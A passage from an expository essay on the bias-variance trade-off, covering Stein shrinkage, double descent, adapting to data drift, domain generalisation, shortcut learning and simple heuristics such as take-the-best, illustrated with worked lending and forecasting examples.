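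Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, tried the method on baseball. They took 18 major league players who had each batted 45 times early in the 1970 season, and predicted each player's batting average, the share of attempts that produce a hit, for the rest of the season. They started with the obvious prediction, each player's average so far, transformed these averages so that they had nearly the same variance, and then pulled each one towards the group's average. On the transformed scale, the formula kept only about a fifth of each player's distance from the group's average.

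| Player | First 45 attempts | Shrunken estimate | Rest of season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clemente | .400 | .290 | .346 |
| F. Robinson | .378 | .286 | .298 |
| E. Rodriguez | .222 | .254 | .226 |
| Munson | .178 | .244 | .316 |

On the transformed scale, the total squared error fell from 17.56 to 5.01, and the shrunken estimate was closer for 15 of the 18 players. One exception was Roberto Clemente, whom Efron and Morris had included because he was an unusually good hitter, which made the test harder for their method. Anyone who knew his earlier record would have had good reason not to pull his estimate so far towards the others.

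The guarantee covers only the total error. For a single one of the 18 quantities, the expected error can be more than four times as large as without shrinking. Efron and Morris therefore tried a version that limits how far any estimate can move. In theory, it cuts the worst case to about one and a half times the unshrunken error while keeping 80 percent of the overall savings. It estimated Clemente's average at .351, close to his actual .346, but its total error for these 18 players was somewhat higher than that of full shrinkage.

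They also applied a related method to blood tests for the infection toxoplasmosis in 36 cities in El Salvador, where some cities had much noisier figures than others. The method introduced the most bias where the measurements were least reliable. The city with the highest measured rate, 29 percent above expectation, had a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, and the method reduced its figure to 3.5 percent. The city with the next highest rate, 21 percent above expectation, had a standard deviation of only 4 points, and its figure fell only to 19 percent.

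The theorem holds even for unrelated quantities. Suppose a statistician adds a nineteenth quantity to the baseball data, the share of foreign cars in Chicago, and finds 40 percent in a sample. The nineteen figures average about 27 percent, so shrinking puts the estimated share of foreign cars below 40 percent. If the statistician had recorded domestic cars instead, shrinking would have pulled their share below the sample figure of 60 percent and so put the share of foreign cars above 40 percent. Vassend and colleagues point out that both procedures lower the expected total error, although they move the car estimate in opposite directions. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that shrinking moves any particular estimate in the right direction. With batting averages there is a separate reason to think so, because major league players have broadly similar abilities and an extreme start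 is often partly luck.

### Fitting curves to temperatures

Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, used the bias-variance formula to explain how people who ignore information can make better predictions. Their first demonstration used London's daily mean temperatures in 2000. They drew random samples of 30 days, fitted polynomials of various degrees to them, and checked the curves against the days left out. The fit to the sampled days kept improving up to degree 12, the highest they tried, but the error on the other days fell until degree 4 and then rose.

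The experiment with London's weather cannot separate bias from variance because nobody knows the true curve behind the data. For their second demonstration in *Homo heuristicus and the Bias–Variance Dilemma*, Brighton and Gigerenzer invented a place whose temperature followed a cubic curve, a polynomial of degree 3. They drew 30 days at random, added measurement errors with a variance of 4, fitted a polynomial, and repeated this with fresh samples. The gap between the average fitted curve and the true curve shows the bias, and the spread of the individual curves around that average shows the variance.

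Straight lines and polynomials of degree 2 were biased because neither can take the shape of a cubic. From degree 3 upwards the bias was zero, but beyond degree 3 the variance grew because the extra bends fitted the measurement errors, so the biased curve of degree 2 predicted better than the unbiased curve of degree 10. Degree 3 predicted best because it was unbiased and had no unnecessary bends. The simulation is therefore good evidence against preferring a method merely because it is unbiased, but a forecaster who knew that the truth was cubic would have had no reason to use the biased curve.

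Both demonstrations test predictions for days from the same year or the same fixed curve. They show how well a model predicts from a small, noisy sample, but they don't test how well it would predict if the climate changed.

### The "bias bias"

Brighton and Gigerenzer (2015), in *The bias bias*, argue that many researchers have a "bias bias", meaning that they develop, use or prefer models that probably have low bias while paying little or no attention to models with low variance. One symptom is judging a model only by how well it fits data already collected, which doesn't reveal the harm done by variance. Another is trying only one model, which doesn't show whether a simpler one would have predicted better. Brighton and Gigerenzer also dispute the assumption that more information and computation always improve accuracy.

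One example is a contest to predict who would buy insurance. A later analysis of eight classes of models from the contest found that differences in performance came overwhelmingly from variance. The winner was naive Bayes, a method that treats each fact about a customer as independent of the others once the outcome is known. That assumption is usually false, but it removes the need to estimate how the facts are related. Many other competitors had tried simple models and then dropped them for finely tuned ones that fitted the training data better.

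Brighton and Gigerenzer go further and say that most researchers in education, sociology and many other social sciences suffer from the bias bias. Their main figure is an estimate from 2000 that, in psychology alone, thousands of articles relied on good fit as the only sign of a good model. That is evidence of a common bad habit, but it is too little to establish what most researchers in other fields do. The charge also fits machine learning less well, because engineers routinely choose between models by their errors on set-aside records, and those errors already include the effects of variance. But the test score doesn't show how much of the error comes from bias and how much from variance. A bank that sees only a high error rate doesn't know whether its model is too crude, in which case a richer model would help, or too sensitive to its sample, in which case a richer model might make things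 worse.

Brighton and Gigerenzer acknowledge that a forecaster can also reduce variance by combining the predictions of many models, which makes the whole system more complex. If ten models had the same bias and their remaining errors were independent, averaging them would leave the bias unchanged and cut the variance to a tenth. Models trained on the same records tend to make similar errors, so the actual reduction is smaller. Under the formula, lower variance reduces error if bias stays the same, and ignoring information is only one way to lower variance.

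### When only the decision matters

A bank that only has to approve or reject loans may not need an accurate probability of repayment. Suppose it approves everyone whose estimated chance of repaying is above one half. An applicant's true chance is 0.9, but the bank's method gives estimates that average 0.6. As a probability, 0.6 is badly wrong, with a squared bias of 0.09, but it leads to the same decision as 0.9 because both are above one half.

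The bias-variance formula for squared error does not describe this situation. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, list several decompositions designed for predictions that are simply right or wrong, including one by Jerome Friedman from 1997 and one by Pedro Domingos from 2000. In a yes/no case with the threshold at one half, the arithmetic is short. If the true chance is m, the best possible decision still turns out wrong with probability 1 − m or m, whichever is smaller. The model adds to this only when its estimate falls on the wrong side of the threshold:

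extra error rate = |2m − 1| × probability that the estimate is on the wrong side

For the applicant with a true chance of 0.9, the unavoidable error rate is 10 percent and the first factor is 0.8. If the estimates follow a bell curve around 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.05, about 2 percent of training samples produce a model that wrongly refuses the applicant, and the error rate is about 12 percent. With a standard deviation of 0.20, about 31 percent of samples produce such a model, and the error rate rises to about 35 percent. The bias is the same in both cases, but it puts the average estimate close enough to the threshold that higher variance leads to many more wrong refusals.

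If the bias grows until the average estimate is 0.45, the effect of variance reverses. The average estimate now leads to the wrong decision, so lower variance makes errors more common. With a standard deviation of 0.01, almost every model refuses the applicant, and the error rate is about 90 percent. With a standard deviation of 0.20, some models approve the applicant by chance, which lowers the error rate to about 58 percent.

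How much bias a decision can tolerate therefore depends on the threshold. One half is the right threshold only if both kinds of mistake cost the same, and for a lender they rarely do. A bank that earns 150 on a repaid loan and loses 850 on a default should lend only if the chance of repayment is above 0.85. If it estimated that chance at 0.6 for an applicant whose true chance is 0.9, it would turn away someone on whom it could expect to earn 50. If the bank based interest rates on the probability of default, it would also set the wrong rate.

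Naive Bayes can give a biased probability and still lead to the right decision. Suppose a steady income and a long time in the same job each triple the odds of repayment, but the second adds nothing once the bank knows the first. Starting from even odds, the correct chance of repayment for someone with both is 75 percent. Naive Bayes treats the two facts as independent, so it counts the same evidence twice and arrives at 90 percent. If the bank lends whenever the chance is above 50 percent, this error doesn't change its decision, but if it requires 85 percent, it makes a loan it should refuse.

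### Why very large models can break the pattern

The U-shaped curve suggests that adding parameters, or adjustable numbers, to a model will eventually make its predictions worse. Yet deep networks with more parameters than training examples often predict well, even when they fit their training data perfectly. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) found a pattern, which they named double descent, that includes both facts. As a model grows, its error on new cases first falls and then rises, as in the U-shaped curve. The error peaks around the point where the model has just enough parameters to fit every training example exactly, then falls again as the model grows further.

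In one experiment, researchers trained a simple kind of network on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. With 10,000 features, one for each training example, the model fitted the training data exactly but was useless for classifying new digits. With more features, its error on new digits fell dramatically, eventually below the lowest point of the U-shaped error curve. The researchers found similar curves for other networks and for methods built from decision trees.

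At the peak, there is essentially only one way to fit all the data, and the model's curve has to bend sharply to pass through every accidental error. A larger model can fit the same data in many ways, and the training procedure determines which fit results. In the digit experiment, it produced the solution with the smallest weights, which tends to be smooth. Belkin and colleagues illustrated this by fitting ten points on a graph with two models, one with 40 features and one with 4,000. Both passed through all ten points, but on a comparable scale the larger model's weights were less than a quarter of the size, and its curve was visibly smoother. Selecting the smoothest fit is an inductive bias, related to the bias toward simple functions that Mingard and colleagues measured in deep networks.

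Gigerenzer and Brighton's largest polynomial had 13 coefficients for 30 observations, too few to fit the data exactly and show a second descent. *Bayesian Double Descent* (2025) extends a similar exercise to degree 50. The test error falls until about degree 5, as in the traditional account, and falls again among the highest degrees, where the fitting method selects the exact fit with the smallest coefficients. The earlier network experiments may also have shown a trace of the effect. In 1992, Geman and colleagues noticed that variance dipped in their largest digit-recognition networks, and suspected that incomplete training was the cause. Those networks had around 6,400 weights and only 200 training images, so they may have been past the peak, but the pattern is hard to interpret because training was stopped early.

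Double descent refutes the rule that more parameters always mean more variance, along with the textbook warning that a model with no training error will usually predict badly. It leaves the error formula intact. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains double descent mainly as a change in the variance term, which can explode near the peak and shrink again beyond it. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) gives a formula for a case simple enough to calculate: linear regression on large samples with random, equally important features, where the method chooses the exact fit with the smallest weights. If γ is the number of parameters per training example and is greater than 1, then

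expected error = signal × (1 − 1/γ) + noise / (γ − 1)

The first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance. "Signal" stands for the total strength of the true pattern, and "noise" for the variance of the random errors in the training data. With a signal of 1 and noise of 0.25, the formula gives these values:

| Parameters per example | Squared bias | Variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
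| 1.1 | 0.09 | 2.50 | 2.59 |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.93 |

Here, adding parameters lowers the variance and raises the bias, the reverse of the usual trade-off, because the same number of examples determines a smaller share of the pattern and the method sets the rest to zero. The error is lowest at two parameters per example, then rises towards 1, the error of a model that always predicts zero. Larger models therefore do not always predict better. However, Belkin and colleagues found that their models kept improving as they grew on handwritten digits, where smoothness is a good assumption and the features are not all equally informative.

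Counting parameters can also combine different kinds of complexity. When Belkin and colleagues studied random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, they first enlarged a tree until it fitted the data and then added more trees. Adding trees reduces variance through averaging, for the reason given earlier. *Evaluating Double Descent in Machine Learning* (2025), which studies drug resistance in tuberculosis, proposes that double descent appears only when researchers plot several kinds of complexity on a single axis, and that the traditional trade-off returns once they separate them. This explanation fits the forests well, but it's less obvious how it would apply to the polynomials, where only the degree changes.

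*Machine Learning* (2025), a review, presents the U-shaped curve and the double descent curve together and points to regularisation to reconcile them. This is an important correction to the case for bias, because a very large model can have low variance without being simple. However, it still relies on a bias to select one of the many solutions that fit the data.

### Lower variance without the bias

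The squared bias in the error formula is never negative, so bias can reduce the error only by reducing the variance. A method with the same variance and less bias would always have a lower expected squared error, so calling a bias useful means comparing the method with the other methods available.

Combining repeated answers from a model can sometimes reduce variance without adding bias. Hägele and colleagues gave leading AI models of 2025 the same tasks, usually at least 30 times each, and split their errors into a consistent part, which they called bias, and an inconsistent part, which they called variance. Their variance comes from rerunning one trained model, whereas Geman and colleagues' comes from training on different samples. The inconsistent share of the error grew as the models reasoned for longer, and combining several answers reduced it.

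With the instrument from the halving example, averaging four independent readings, each with a variance of 4, gives an unbiased estimate with a variance of 1. Halving a single reading also gives a variance of 1, but adds a squared bias of θ²/4, where θ is the true value. The two estimates are equally accurate if θ is zero, and the average is more accurate at every other value. Halving is worth considering only when the other three readings are unavailable or cost too much.

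## Uncertain and changing environments

A bank's borrowers change over time, unlike the fixed quantity measured in the halving example. Fabi and Hagendorff expect biases to be especially useful where the future differs a good deal from the past. The error formula cannot support that expectation by itself, because it assumes that new cases come from the same source as the training data.

### Risk and uncertainty

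A roulette player knows every pocket where the ball can land and the probability of each. Mousavi and Gigerenzer (2014) call this risk in *Risk, uncertainty, and heuristics*. Under uncertainty, the decision maker does not know all the probabilities, and in many business decisions cannot even list all the options and outcomes.

The economist Frank Knight drew the distinction between measurable risk and uncertainty in 1921. He imagined someone who is allowed to look into an urn of red and black balls but not to count them. That person can form an opinion about the proportion of red balls, which is better than ignorance but isn't a measured probability. Knight thought people base a large share of real decisions on such opinions. A casino can calculate its odds from the design of the wheel, and an insurer can estimate them from long records of similar cases, but a bank that lends to an entirely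 new kind of business can do neither.

Leonard Savage, who laid the foundations of Bayesian decision theory in 1954, assumed what he called a "small world". Brighton (2020), in *Statistical foundations of ecological rationality*, describes this as one in which every possible state, every action and the consequences of each action in each state can be listed. The orthodox approach to larger worlds is to assign probabilities anyway, including probabilities about one's own ignorance. Brighton objects that this changes the problem instead of solving it, and would rather compare how well rival methods predict, without calling any of them optimal. Comparing methods this way is reasonable, but it gives no reason to favour simple ones in advance. It also needs an assumption about the future, because the method that best predicted past cases may not best predict new ones.

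### Scarce data, noisy data and a changed world

Brighton matches each term of the error formula to a source of uncertainty. Chance produces noise, too few observations produce variance, and a model of the wrong form produces bias. Change over time is another source of uncertainty. The mix of cases may change, as when a bank opens a branch in a university town and gets younger applicants. The link between facts and outcomes may also change, as when banks start to fail for different reasons after new regulations.

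One of Brighton's examples compares two methods of locating the home of a burglar who committed 15 burglaries in Baltimore County. One takes the average location of the crimes. The other draws a probability map, on which a spot is less likely to be the burglar's home the farther it is from each crime. With all 15 crimes, the map was almost exactly right and the average location missed by about 1.5 kilometres. Brighton then repeatedly drew smaller samples from these crimes. With fewer than nine, the average location did better, because its estimates varied much less from sample to sample. The burglar's home and habits were the same throughout, so this is evidence only about scarce data. Geman and colleagues' wavy line provided similar evidence about noise.

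Fabi and Hagendorff treat change as more of the same problem. They equate unpredictable data with a difference between training and test sets, and conclude that a larger difference makes overfitting worse. But a model can avoid overfitting completely and still be wrong about a changed world. Suppose an applicant's true chance of repaying moves from m to m′ after training. The expected squared error is then

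(f̄ − m′)² + variance + noise

The variance is the same as before, because it depends only on the training samples. The squared bias now includes the effect of the change, which can add to the method's original bias or cancel it. In the earlier loan example, the biased method's estimates averaged 0.84 with a variance of 0.01, and the unbiased method's averaged 0.90 with a variance of 0.0225. Leaving out the noise, which is the same for both, their errors are:

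| True chance after training | Biased method | Unbiased method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 (no change) | 0.0136 | 0.0225 |
| 0.70 (recession) | 0.0296 | 0.0625 |
| 0.98 (boom) | 0.0296 | 0.0289 |

The biased method happens to be pessimistic, which helps in a recession, but in a boom the same pessimism cancels the benefit of its lower variance. The bank needs some idea of the direction of a change to know whether a bias will help afterwards, and it can't get that from the variance argument.

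### How much of the past to use

Fabi and Hagendorff also suggest that biases can help a system adapt to change faster than complex models that depend on large amounts of old data. The simplest way to test this is to work out how much old data a forecaster should use.

Suppose a bank wants to estimate the current mean of its monthly losses. The mean drifts by d each month, and each month's figure varies around it with a variance of 100. The bank averages the last k figures. The newest is up to date and the oldest is k − 1 months old, so their average age is (k − 1)/2 months and the estimate lags behind the current mean by d(k − 1)/2. Averaging k figures divides the variance by k. The expected squared error is therefore

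d²(k − 1)²/4 + 100/k

| Drift per month | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 6 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 16.7 | 5 |
| 1 | 100 | 50.3 | 22.9 | 95.3 |
| 10 | 100 | 75 | 642 | 9,030 |
| 20 | 100 | 150 | 2,517 | 36,105 |

With no drift, the bank should use all its data. The best choice falls to six months of data with a drift of 1, two months with a drift of 10, and only the latest figure with a drift of 20. A rule that uses only the latest value, like the one Fabi and Hagendorff cite for influenza, can therefore be the best average when change is fast.

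A method with a short memory succeeds in a changing world because ignoring old figures reduces bias, though it adds variance. This is the opposite of the standard account, in which simple rules succeed because the variance they remove by ignoring information outweighs the bias they add. The success of a short memory is therefore not evidence that biased methods do well in a changing world.

Noise and change also have opposite effects on how much past data a rule should use, since more noise favors a longer memory and faster change favors a shorter one. If the variance of the monthly figures were 10 instead of 100, the best memory for a drift of 1 would be three months instead of six. Fabi and Hagendorff say that more noise makes heuristics more likely to beat complex methods, but when a heuristic works by ignoring past data, more noise is a reason to ignore less of it.

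A more complex model can sometimes adapt better than a short memory. If the bank fits a straight line to the last 20 figures and uses its latest point as the estimate, the expected squared error is 18.6 whatever the drift. That is lower than the error of the best average, even for a drift of 1. However, the line relies on the drift being steady. If losses had risen by 10 a month for ten months and then fallen at the same rate, the line would be far from the current mean, while a two-month average would be close to it.

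Many changes are sudden, like a new law. After such a change, some data from before it can still improve a forecast by lowering its variance, although the standard solution is to discard all of the older data. *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2006) proves this, under simplifying assumptions, for a relationship that changes abruptly at one date. Older data are more useful when the change is small, when few observations have accumulated since, and when the old data were less noisy than the new.

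For example, if the bank has four figures since the break, each with a variance of 100, their average has an expected squared error of 25. If the mean jumped by 5 at the break, including the four figures from before the break lowers the error to 18.75. If it jumped by 20, including even one older figure raises the error to 36. Forecasters rarely know the date or size of a break, so Pesaran and Timmermann suggest testing several memory lengths on recent data or averaging the forecasts from all of them. Their analysis assumes that no further break occurs in the period being forecast.

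Computer scientists have derived similar results for learning systems. In one standard setting, which Mazzetto and Upfal (2023) describe in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, a learner uses the latest r examples to choose from a set of candidate rules. Leaving out constants, the gap between its error and that of the best candidate is at most about

√(ν/r) + rΔ

Here Δ limits how much the world can change between one example and the next, and ν measures how rich the set of candidates is. The best r is proportional to (ν/Δ²)^(1/3), which makes the total proportional to (νΔ)^(1/3). Dividing ν by eight therefore halves both the memory the learner needs and the bound on the gap.

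Change makes old data misleading, so only recent data are usable, and low variance is valuable when there are few of them. This is a better argument for simple models under change than the one about overfitting. But the formula measures only the gap between the chosen rule and the best rule in the set, so a simpler set helps only if it contains a rule that is good for present conditions.

Engineers need not build in a fixed, human-like preference for recent events, because an algorithm can adjust how much past data it uses. Mazzetto and Upfal's algorithm starts with the latest example and keeps doubling the number of recent examples it uses until the longer and shorter records differ by clearly more than sampling error. It doesn't need to know the rate of drift, yet its error bound is within a constant factor of the best that the same kind of calculation could achieve with that knowledge.

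### Which assumptions carry over to new conditions

Even recent data are useful only if some pattern in them continues. In *Machine Learning and the Ethics of Induction*, Ratti calls this assumption the uniformity of nature and distinguishes it from inductive biases, which select among the many ways the future could resemble the past. Researchers in domain generalisation try to find patterns that will last by training a model on data from several sets of conditions, such as several hospitals, and favouring features that behave the same way in all of them.

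Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared eight methods designed for data that differ from the training data with plain training, which only minimises errors on the training data. They trained 45,900 networks on seven image collections. One task was to recognise objects in a style of picture, such as cartoons, that was missing from the training data. No specialised method beat plain training by more than one percentage point on average, under any of three ways of choosing the settings.

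Plain training also included useful assumptions. For most of the collections, the researchers randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured the training pictures, which makes it harder for a network to rely on position or colour. The experiment is therefore evidence against the eight additional assumptions, but not against assumptions in general. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz stress that every method makes an untestable assumption about new conditions, and that "only time can tell" whether that assumption was a good choice.

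One of their collections, Colored MNIST, consists of handwritten digits whose colour helps predict the right answer in some conditions and misleads in others. A method called invariant risk minimisation looks for features that support the same predictor in every training condition. When the researchers chose the settings using images from the training conditions, this method scored 51.8 percent and plain training scored 52.0 percent. When they used images from the new conditions instead, the scores were 70.2 and 58.5 percent. The method's extra assumption helped only when the researchers used information that a forecaster would not normally have.

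*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) reports tests on another version of the coloured digits. With 500 training images, plain training scored 69 percent under new conditions, invariant risk minimisation scored 72 percent, and a model that saw only grey images scored 82 percent. With 2,000 images, the scores were 90, 91 and 93 percent. The researchers knew that removing colour was a correct restriction, and it helped most when data were scarce.

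Later tests have not overturned the main result for plain training, though there are exceptions. On smartphone data about people's movements, *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) found no alternative training objective that did significantly better than plain training, and several did significantly worse in one of its two settings. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) presents a method that beat plain training by 38.9 percentage points on pictures of birds with misleading backgrounds, but the method also trained on a few unlabelled pictures from the new conditions. According to *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025), large pretrained models may already have seen similar pictures during training, so tests of these models may not measure how well they handle new conditions.

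Making predictions from tables of facts about people is closer to a bank's problem. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, collected 15 yes/no prediction tasks, each with a natural change such as a new region or a new group of patients. They tried 19 methods, and none consistently beat the standard ones. Methods that were more accurate under familiar conditions also tended to be more accurate under new ones. Some methods designed for robustness lost less accuracy after the change, but they were less accurate to begin with.

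The loss varied widely between tasks. A standard model lost 1.3 percentage points when it predicted incomes in new regions, and 22.6 points when it predicted repayment of home-equity loans by borrowers with a different estimated risk. These losses are probably not typical, because Gardner and colleagues chose only tasks where standard models had a measurable loss.

A more principled restriction is to let a model use only the causes of an outcome, because causal links may persist when other patterns break down. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) tested this on 16 tasks, most of them from Gardner and colleagues' collection. To predict diabetes, for example, the strictest causal model used education, past smoking, sex and marital status, but not high blood pressure, which diabetes can cause. In all 16 tasks, models that used every available feature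 were more accurate, under both familiar and new conditions. Models also predicted better under new conditions when they used consequences of the outcome as well as its causes.

Nastl and Hardt do not think this refutes the theory. The theory shows that a causal predictor has the smallest worst-case error if the data include all direct causes, the causal mechanism stays fixed, and the other conditions can change by any amount. Real tabular datasets rarely include every cause, and most real changes are milder than the worst case.

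*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (Machlanski, Riley and colleagues, 2025) examined three of the datasets with the largest gaps. Many features that Nastl and Hardt had labelled causal had an unstable link to the outcome, while many of the others had a stable one. In a simulation where the non-causal links reversed after training, the causal model performed better. The two papers' findings are compatible. Restricting a model to causal features protects it against large changes in the other features, but in these 16 tasks, leaving those features out hurt performance more than the protection helped.

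Recent models for tables come with much richer assumptions because developers pretrain them on huge numbers of other tables, many of them artificial. In *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026) tested nine such models on three tasks from Gardner and colleagues' collection. They conclude that all nine got worse under new conditions. Their breakdown by type of pretraining includes a few slight improvements, but no type made the models robust.

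Engineers have also tried to build change into a model's assumptions. One model learned from artificial tables in which the causal relationships evolve over time. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, tested it on 14 datasets and found that it did not remove the losses and made predictions measurably worse on three datasets. Real changes may not resemble the artificial ones, so assumptions about how the world changes can be as wrong as assuming that it stays stable.

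Nguyen and colleagues propose an alarm that detects when new cases differ from the data a model was trained on. It briefly retrains part of the model to contradict its own predictions on a new batch of cases while still getting a set of known cases right. These aims conflict when the new batch resembles the old data, so if the model can satisfy both unusually easily, the batch is probably different and the model's predictions for it may be unreliable. A bank could then send that batch of loan applications to a loan officer, without having to predict how its borrowers would change.

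### Shortcuts and the purpose of a model

A model can also fail under new conditions because it relied on a superficial feature of its training data, as did the earlier rule that refused one broker's clients. Robert Geirhos and colleagues discussed this problem in 2020 as "shortcut learning". Fabi and Hagendorff recount a well-known example from a 2018 study by Zech and colleagues. A network learned to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays by relying on a metal token that marked scans from a particular hospital, and it failed on images from a new hospital.

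Fabi and Hagendorff compare this to how animals act on one helpful cue. They regard the network as well adapted to its original hospital and blame the experimenters for supplying data with too little variety. They also call a network that recognises cows only on meadows ecologically rational, meaning that its rule fits its environment. They agree that a deeper understanding is worth aiming for.

The X-ray network is a poor example of a useful rule, even in its original environment. Suppose that 90 percent of the scans from one hospital show pneumonia, and 10 percent of those from another. A network that labeled all patients at the first hospital ill and all those at the second healthy would be right 90 percent of the time. But it would give all patients at the same hospital the same diagnosis, so doctors could not use it to decide whom to treat, even though the token would help to predict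 the labels in the training data.

The cow network is harder to judge. A farmer who counts cows in a fenced meadow might be satisfied with it, but one who wants an alarm when a cow strays onto the road would find that it failed in the cases that mattered. The model's purpose, as well as its training data, determines which environment the rule has to fit. Fabi and Hagendorff's defence is also hard to reconcile with their main argument, because they recommend biases for a changing world and these shortcuts work only while the world stays the same.

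Shortcuts occur in newer systems too. Reward models score the answers of other AI systems during training, and some judge answers that combine pictures and text. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) found that such models learned to rely on the text alone, which worked on familiar data but not on new data. A training method that discouraged this raised average accuracy in six unfamiliar settings from 68.1 to 78.5 percent. Removing shortcuts can also have drawbacks. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) reports that two models trained on pictures in which common shortcuts mislead got better at new kinds of misleading pictures but worse at ordinary ones.

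*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes a simulation that shows how much accuracy a model can lose when its environment changes. An object's shape determines its label, and its colour agrees with the label in 98 percent of the training cases but only 2 percent of the test cases. A model trained in the ordinary way is about 99 percent accurate in training and 14 percent accurate in the test. A model that uses only shape is about 85 percent accurate in both.

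On these figures, the shape model is the better choice if the chance of such a reversal is more than about one in six. The training data do not show how likely a reversal is, and the colour shortcut would score better on set-aside records from the same source. A bank or hospital has to estimate the chance of a reversal from what it knows about where and when it will use the model.

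## Simple decision rules as strong assumptions

Training data can't show how likely conditions are to change, so a forecaster might prefer a method that relies very little on that data. Some of the simplest such methods come from psychologists' research on heuristics. Fabi and Hagendorff's fourth premise, that human cognitive biases are useful restrictions, gets most of its support from Gigerenzer's favourable view of heuristics.

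### Two views of heuristics

In the 1950s Herbert Simon argued that people "satisfice", meaning they set a minimum standard and take the first option that meets it. He thought this sensible for problems such as chess, where no person or computer can work out the perfect sequence of moves. Tversky and Kahneman's experiments in the 1970s instead linked heuristics with error. In one, they asked people whether each of the letters K, L, N, R and V is more common as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but two-thirds of participants chose first place for most of them. Tversky and Kahneman attributed this to availability, since words that start with a given letter come to mind more easily.

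Gigerenzer and Brighton object that these five letters are unusual, since most consonants are more common in first place. They also point out that the experiment did not measure how easily words came to mind. Sedlmeier, Hertwig and Gigerenzer measured this in 1998 with a larger set of letters, by counting how many words people could recall in a fixed time and timing how quickly they produced the first one. Neither measure predicted people's estimates, which roughly followed the true frequencies but were too high for rare letters and too low for common ones.

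One criticism of "availability" and "representativeness" is that the terms label heuristics without specifying procedures. Psychologists have used representativeness to explain why people expect black after a run of reds at roulette, and also why they expect a basketball player who has just scored several times to score again. Kahneman and Tversky replied in 1996 that researchers can measure representativeness empirically and so need not define it in advance. That may be enough for psychology, but an engineer who wants to build a heuristic into an algorithm needs a procedure.

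The two schools also disagree about whether using a heuristic means losing accuracy. On the conventional account, people accept some loss of accuracy to save effort, and would use all the information if doing so took no effort. Gigerenzer claims that ignoring information can improve accuracy. When data and computing power are cheap, only his claim gives engineers much reason to copy heuristics.

### Tallying and take-the-best

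Two of the rules that Gigerenzer's group studied are simple enough to run by hand. Both are used to judge which of two options scores higher on some quantity, for example which of two cities has more inhabitants. They rely on cues, which are yes/no facts coded as 1 if they suggest a higher score and 0 if they don't.

| Step | Tallying | Take-the-best |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Look up every cue, in any order | Look up cues one at a time, from most to least valid |
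| Stopping | Stop when no cues are left | Stop at the first cue on which the options differ |
| Decision | Choose the option with more 1s | Choose the option with a 1 on that cue |

If the rule finds no difference between the options, it guesses. The validity of a cue is the share of correct answers it gives among the pairs it can tell apart:

validity = R / (R + W)

where R is the number of right answers and W the number of wrong ones. Suppose a forecaster knows the populations of five invented cities:

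| City | Population | Top football team | Airport | Port | University |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900,000 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 600,000 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 300,000 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 200,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| E | 100,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Validity** | | 6/6 = 1.00 | 5/6 = 0.83 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 4/6 = 0.67 |

The airport cue, for example, distinguishes six pairs and is wrong only about B and C. Now the forecaster compares two new cities. F has an airport but no team, port or university. G has a port and a university but no team or airport. Take-the-best checks the team first, finds no difference, then checks the airport and picks F without looking at the other two cues. Tallying counts one point for F and two for G, and picks G.

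Both rules are equivalent to formulas that add up weighted cues. Tallying gives every cue the same weight. With four cues, take-the-best makes the same choices as a formula with weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1. Psychologists call such weights noncompensatory, because no combination of less valid cues can outweigh a more valid one. A regression would estimate all four weights from the data, whereas tallying learns at most each cue's direction and take-the-best learns only the directions and an order. These are very strong restrictions of the same kind as limiting Mitchell's learner to conjunctions.

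The better answer depends on how the cues are related. If their errors are independent, their odds multiply. The airport favours F by 5 to 1, while the port and the university favour G by 3 to 1 and 2 to 1, or 6 to 1 together, so G is slightly more likely to be larger. But if universities are mostly in port cities, the port and university cues partly repeat the same evidence, and F may be the better choice.

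Which rule is ecologically rational depends on the environment. Todd and Gigerenzer (*Environments That Make Us Smart*, 2007) describe the mind as having an "adaptive toolbox" of such rules, each suited to particular kinds of problem.

### Contests between simple and complex methods

In the 1970s Robyn Dawes and others found that formulas with equal weights predicted almost as well as linear regression, and sometimes better. But they had tested only regression on new cases, so the comparison wasn't quite fair. Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein corrected this in 1999 with 20 data sets, ten of them from a textbook on regression. One task was to predict which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate. Gigerenzer and Brighton report that regression fitted the known cases best, but tallying and take-the-best were more accurate on new ones, averaged over the 20 sets. Take-the-best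 looked up only 2.4 cues on average, while the other two methods used 7.7. Experienced decision theorists whom the group asked beforehand typically expected take-the-best to do 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression.

Ordinary regression is a weak baseline when data are scarce because it has no regularisation. The researchers also reduced each measurement to whether it was above or below the median, which removed detail that regression might have used. The result shows that very simple rules can predict well, but a regularised regression might have done better.

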